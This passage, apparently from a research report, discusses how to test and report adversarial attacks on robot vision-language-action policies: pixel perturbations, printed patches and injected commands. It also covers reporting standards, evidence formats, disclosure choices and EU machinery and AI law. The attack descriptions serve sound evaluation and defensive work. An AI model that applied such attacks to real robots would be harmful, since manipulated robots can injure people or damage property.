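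Safety measures can affect the results, so they have to be the same in every condition. Slowing the arm means the camera takes more pictures per centimetre of movement, which gives an attack more chances to affect the policy but also gives the policy more chances to correct itself. A force limit may stop the arm just before it would have broken something, so the log should record each time a limit takes effect.

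The tester should also decide before the trials how to score episodes that the operator stops. Suppose the operator stops 6 of 20 attacked episodes and the robot fails 5 of the other 14. Leaving out the stopped episodes gives a failure rate of 36%, while counting them as failures gives 55%. An operator who knows that an attack is under way may also stop the robot sooner. Using a random patch as the control can reduce this bias, because the operator may not be able to tell it from the attack patch.

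## What a report should contain

An attack success rate (ASR) can be correct and still mislead readers if the report omits the conditions under which it was measured. The table lists what a report should include and what readers might wrongly conclude if each item is missing.

| Item | What to state | Possible misreading without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | Stub, simulation or hardware, next to every result | A check of the test software shows that an attack works on robots |
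| Policy | Model, version, hash of the weights file, scaling file and settings | The result applies to every model with a similar name |
| Simulator and tasks | Software versions, suite, tasks and starting states | The policy would behave the same way on other tasks |
| Threat model | What the attacker changes, knows and wants | Anyone with a sticker could do what in fact requires the weights |
| Strengths tried | Every budget, patch size or text limit, including those with no effect | The policy can withstand anything weaker than the reported attack |
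| Computation | Rounds, restarts, hardware and running time | A robust policy, and not a weak search, explains a low ASR |
| Success predicate | The exact rule, and whether anyone has calibrated it | Every hit was dangerous |
| Clean success rate | The rate measured in the same setup | The attack caused all the failures |
| Controls | Results with no attack and with a harmless change of the same kind | Only the attacker's design could have had this effect |
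| Counts | Hits, episodes, tasks and an interval | Ten hits in ten episodes are as conclusive as 1,000 in 1,000 |
| Exclusions | How many episodes or seeds, why, and when the tester set the rule | The rate covers every episode |
| Null results | Every attack with no effect and every test that didn't run | The tester tried only the attacks that worked |

A model's name alone rarely identifies the policy. Pan and colleagues ran π0.5 with five refinement steps per action chunk, while Tae and Lee describe ten, so two reports on "π0.5" may cover policies that calculate actions differently from the same weights. The scaling file, which converts the network's output into movement, matters just as much. In Tai's replays, loading the wrong one made nearly every episode fail.

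It also helps to publish the result of each episode. According to its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), roboeval saves the software version, the configuration, and the details and outcome of every episode in each run. Unlike a single percentage, such a file lets other researchers recount the successes, pair episodes by seed or apply a stricter success predicate.

Testers should report a test that failed to run separately from an attack that failed. If the simulator crashes in 10 of 50 episodes and the attack has no effect in the rest, the report should list 0 successful attacks in 40 episodes, plus 10 crashes. QAtration, a chatbot-testing tool listed on PyPI, records every check that couldn't run and never counts it as a pass. Its developers also don't accept a detected breach as evidence if the same detector flags a fifth of ordinary traffic.

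### Two model entries

The entries below use published figures. Pan and colleagues found a strong effect on π0.5, and Provael found none on SmolVLA with an attack it lists as "patch". OpenPI is the public code for the π models.

| Item | Pixel attack on π0.5 | Attack listed as "patch" on SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | Simulation | Simulation |
| Policy | π0.5 from OpenPI, five refinement steps, no file hash | SmolVLA, no version or file hash |
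| Tasks | LIBERO Spatial, task 1 | LIBERO Object, all ten tasks |
| Threat model | White-box attacker changes the camera pictures in software to make the task fail | Not stated: neither what the attack changes nor whether it needs the weights |
| Strength | ε = 3/255 | Not stated |
| Computation | 40 rounds per picture, no restarts, four RTX 4090 cards; running time not stated | Not stated for this attack |
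| Success predicate | Robot doesn't complete the task | Robot leaves its configured normal range (not calibrated) |
| Clean success rate | 100% | 84% (42 of 50) |
| Result | Drop of 0.98 over nine seeds | 0 hits in 50 episodes |
| Controls | Random noise at 3/255: drop of 0.00 | No attack: 2 hits in 50; no harmless change of the same kind |
| Exclusions | One of ten seeds, for a clean success rate below 0.8 | None stated |

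Filling in the entry for π0.5 exposes two problems in the paper. Pan and colleagues say the clean success rate on task 1 was 100% for all seeds, yet they excluded a seed for falling below 80%. They also leave the number of episodes unclear. If they ran each seed five times, as the single-seed results suggest, 44 failures in 45 episodes would give 0.98, and the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 88% to nearly 100%. The "± 0.06" printed after the drop is the spread between seeds, which readers could easily mistake for a confidence interval.

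The gap between the attack and random noise is so large that these problems cast little doubt on the main finding. The entry supports this summary: "In simulation, an attacker with the model's weights and control of the camera pictures made π0.5 fail almost every episode of one LIBERO task by changing each pixel value by at most 3/255. Random noise within the same limit had no effect."

An accurate summary of the null result is "In 50 simulated episodes across the ten LIBERO Object tasks, the attack that Provael lists as 'patch' never drove SmolVLA out of its configured normal range." The report should include the interval with this summary, which is 0 to 7.1% if the episodes are independent and 0 to 27.8% if each task counts only once. "SmolVLA resists patches" would be too broad because it covers every patch and every task, and "resists" suggests that the policy coped with a serious attempt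 to disturb it. According to Provael's card, the project "has no image-space patch attack", so the result isn't evidence about patches in the camera pictures.

When a test puts a patch in the picture, the summary of a null result should also give the patch's strength. With invented figures, it could read "a patch 32 pixels wide in the main camera's picture, calculated with the model's weights in 500 rounds". Readers could then see that the test did not include a patch 64 pixels wide, or one in the wrist camera's picture. The same wording should appear in the title and abstract, since many people read nothing else.

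### Machine-readable evidence files

Provael also writes its results in three file formats that security teams already use for ordinary software, so a company could, in principle, load robot test results into its existing tools.

Programs that search source code for mistakes can report their findings in SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, which lists the rules they checked and the places where the code breaks them. A robot test could list each attack as a rule and its result as a finding. SARIF has no dedicated field for an attack success rate, its interval or its benign control, so a tool that shows only the standard fields might display the finding without the control. SARIF can record checks that didn't run, and QAtration uses it for this. Scribe Security's *Policy Result Evaluation* describes software that can wrap a SARIF file in an attestation, a signed record that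 lets the recipient detect later changes.

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a format for recording what an assessor checked, how they checked it, what they observed and what risks remain. An OSCAL file could link a requirement such as "test the policy against altered pictures" to the run that tested it.

A CycloneDX ML-BOM is a bill of materials for a machine-learning system. The security company Snyk says its tool tracks details for such a file that include a model's author, supplier, download location, licence and hash. The hash is a short code calculated from the model file's contents, which readers can use to check whether they have exactly the model that was tested. For a robot policy, the list should also include the scaling file. CycloneDX can also hold claims about security requirements and the evidence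 for them, according to OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to Attestations*.

None of these formats makes an experiment more accurate. A valid, signed file can contain an ASR based on an uncalibrated predicate or on a stub.

As a further safeguard against copying errors, Provael's website had eleven automatic checks in August 2026 that blocked a rebuild if a published number no longer matched the stored results. Provael's maintainer wrote that most of these checks exist because a particular wrong claim had got past the earlier ones, and an errata page lists the claims he got wrong. Checking published numbers automatically is a good habit and takes little effort once the results are in a file.

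The checks can't detect errors in the stored results, though, and they don't seem to cover what the maintainer writes elsewhere. His August funding appeal and the project card still give different numbers of hits without an attack. A number can also mislead even when it matches its source. The card reports coverage of 8 of the 10 risks in the Embodied AI Security Top 10, a list the maintainer drafted himself, even though most of Provael's attack families had run only against a stub.

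These files and checks come from one small project, and there is little sign so far that others will adopt them. In September 2026, the only submitter to Provael's leaderboard was not independent of the project, and nobody had forked the code. The maintainer lists lack of interest in the evidence format among the likelier reasons the project could fail.

### How much of an attack to publish

Publishing an attack in full lets other researchers repeat the test, but it also makes the attack easier to misuse. Pan and colleagues published their method and overall results and offer their original data on request, but they are withholding settings tuned for practical attacks until defences are available. They set no date and tested no defence, so the wait could be long. The paper includes the attack's objective and many of its settings, so withholding the rest will probably slow a skilled attacker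 more than stop them.

Provael's maintainer publishes his attack code under an open licence so developers can test their own policies. He limits the risk by running attacks only in simulation and leaving out content meant to cause harm in the real world. The researchers who trained a language model to edit robots' commands and those who simulated interference with cameras and microphones have also released their code.

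It makes sense to decide case by case whether to publish a finished attack, depending on what someone could do with it. Pan and colleagues' patterns are of little use to a stranger, because the attacker has to control the camera images and calculate a new pattern for each one. But anyone with a printer can use a patch that works on many tasks, and anyone can copy an injected sentence. The case for withholding finished patches and exact wording is therefore stronger than the case for withholding a general description of the method.

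Publishing most of what readers need to judge a result carries little risk. They need the limits on the attack, the seeds, the success predicate, the controls and the outcome of each episode. The adversarial patch itself is rarely necessary, and the tester can send it to the model's developer and an independent reviewer.

Withholding the wording of edited commands is a harder problem, because readers can't check whether each command still describes the original task. One solution is to publish people's ratings of what each edited command means and let a reviewer check those ratings against the wording.

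Waiting for a fix also works less well for open models than for ordinary software, because anyone who has downloaded the vulnerable weights can keep using them after the developer releases a better version. A fixed waiting period, often 90 days in software security research, at least gives the developer a warning without delaying publication indefinitely.

### What European law may require

Two European laws could lead an assessor to ask about attacks on a robot policy. Neither sets a maximum attack success rate (ASR) or a minimum number of test episodes, so no test result establishes compliance with either law.

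The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines, including robots. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The "Protection against corruption" section of Annex III covers accidental or deliberate interference with safety-critical software and data. Another section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, where the risks call for it. The second requirement seems more relevant to a planted sign or patch, which doesn't change the robot's software.

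Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories that a third party must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The third party is usually a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has approved for this work.

Many VLAs may fall outside that category. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as something that serves a safety function, is sold separately and isn't necessary for the machine to work. A camera system that stops the arm when a person comes close could fit this definition. A VLA that moves the arm probably doesn't, because the robot can't do its job without it. It's also debatable whether a model whose weights no longer change counts as self-evolving. The general safety requirements still apply to the whole robot, unless it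 was built for research and temporary use in a laboratory.

A later change, including a software change, counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a hazard requiring new protective measures. A company that retrains its policy after the sale may therefore have to show which version it tested, and a file hash makes that easy.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, addresses these attacks more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which would include adversarial patches.

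In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and took machinery out of their direct scope, so Article 15 won't apply directly to AI in an industrial robot. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses of AI |
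| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, and the matching requirements for machinery |

The new requirements must ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected", as quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. These parts include Article 15, but the Commission has some freedom in how it adapts them. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the effect of the new requirements will depend on their exact content.

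In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the gap until August 2028. In their example, an AI braking system on a forklift truck fails to recognise a person, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act during the gap, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

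The AI-specific duties will arrive late, but manufacturers still have duties before then. EUROGIP says the general safety requirements continue to apply in full. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks even before the new standards exist, and to consider the current state of science and technology to avoid liability. Published attacks on VLAs are arguably part of that state of science, so a manufacturer that ignored them could find its decision hard to defend after an accident.

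The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to the accompanying explanation, a system intended only for automation has no safety function, but a VLA that only moves objects might still qualify because its failure could cause harm. The definition matters because the new machinery requirements will cover only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. As originally adopted, the Act also classed a system as high-risk only if the product needed third-party assessment, which many robots don't.

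### ISO 10218 and the question of precedent

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. theproductionagent cites the change as one reason robot makers will need evidence from security tests, although he dates it to 2026. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers often follow such standards to help show that they meet the law. Industrial cybersecurity mostly means keeping unauthorised people out of the control system. Someone who leaves a sign on a table hasn't entered any system, so it's uncertain whether an assessor would expect a test for this kind of attack.

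It's also uncertain whether assessors would accept simulated attacks as evidence. Provael's maintainer says he can't find a public example of a notified body, or a testing company such as TÜV, UL, SGS or Intertek, citing a named third-party AI red-teaming tool (one that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) in a conformity assessment. Nobody has independently confirmed the result of his search. He wrote in August that one phone call would settle the question but that he hadn't made it.

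The official texts make his statement plausible. The Digital Omnibus attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems. Assessment bodies must also be designated under the AI Act before they can assess high-risk systems under it. Neither the high-risk rules nor the Machinery Regulation applies yet, so there have been few occasions to cite such a tool.

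A public search could also miss examples, because manufacturers rarely publish the technical files that document compliance. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that assessors would reject simulated attacks. A manufacturer that wants to rely on such tests should first ask its notified body which simulator and success predicate it would accept, and how many trials it would want on the physical robot.
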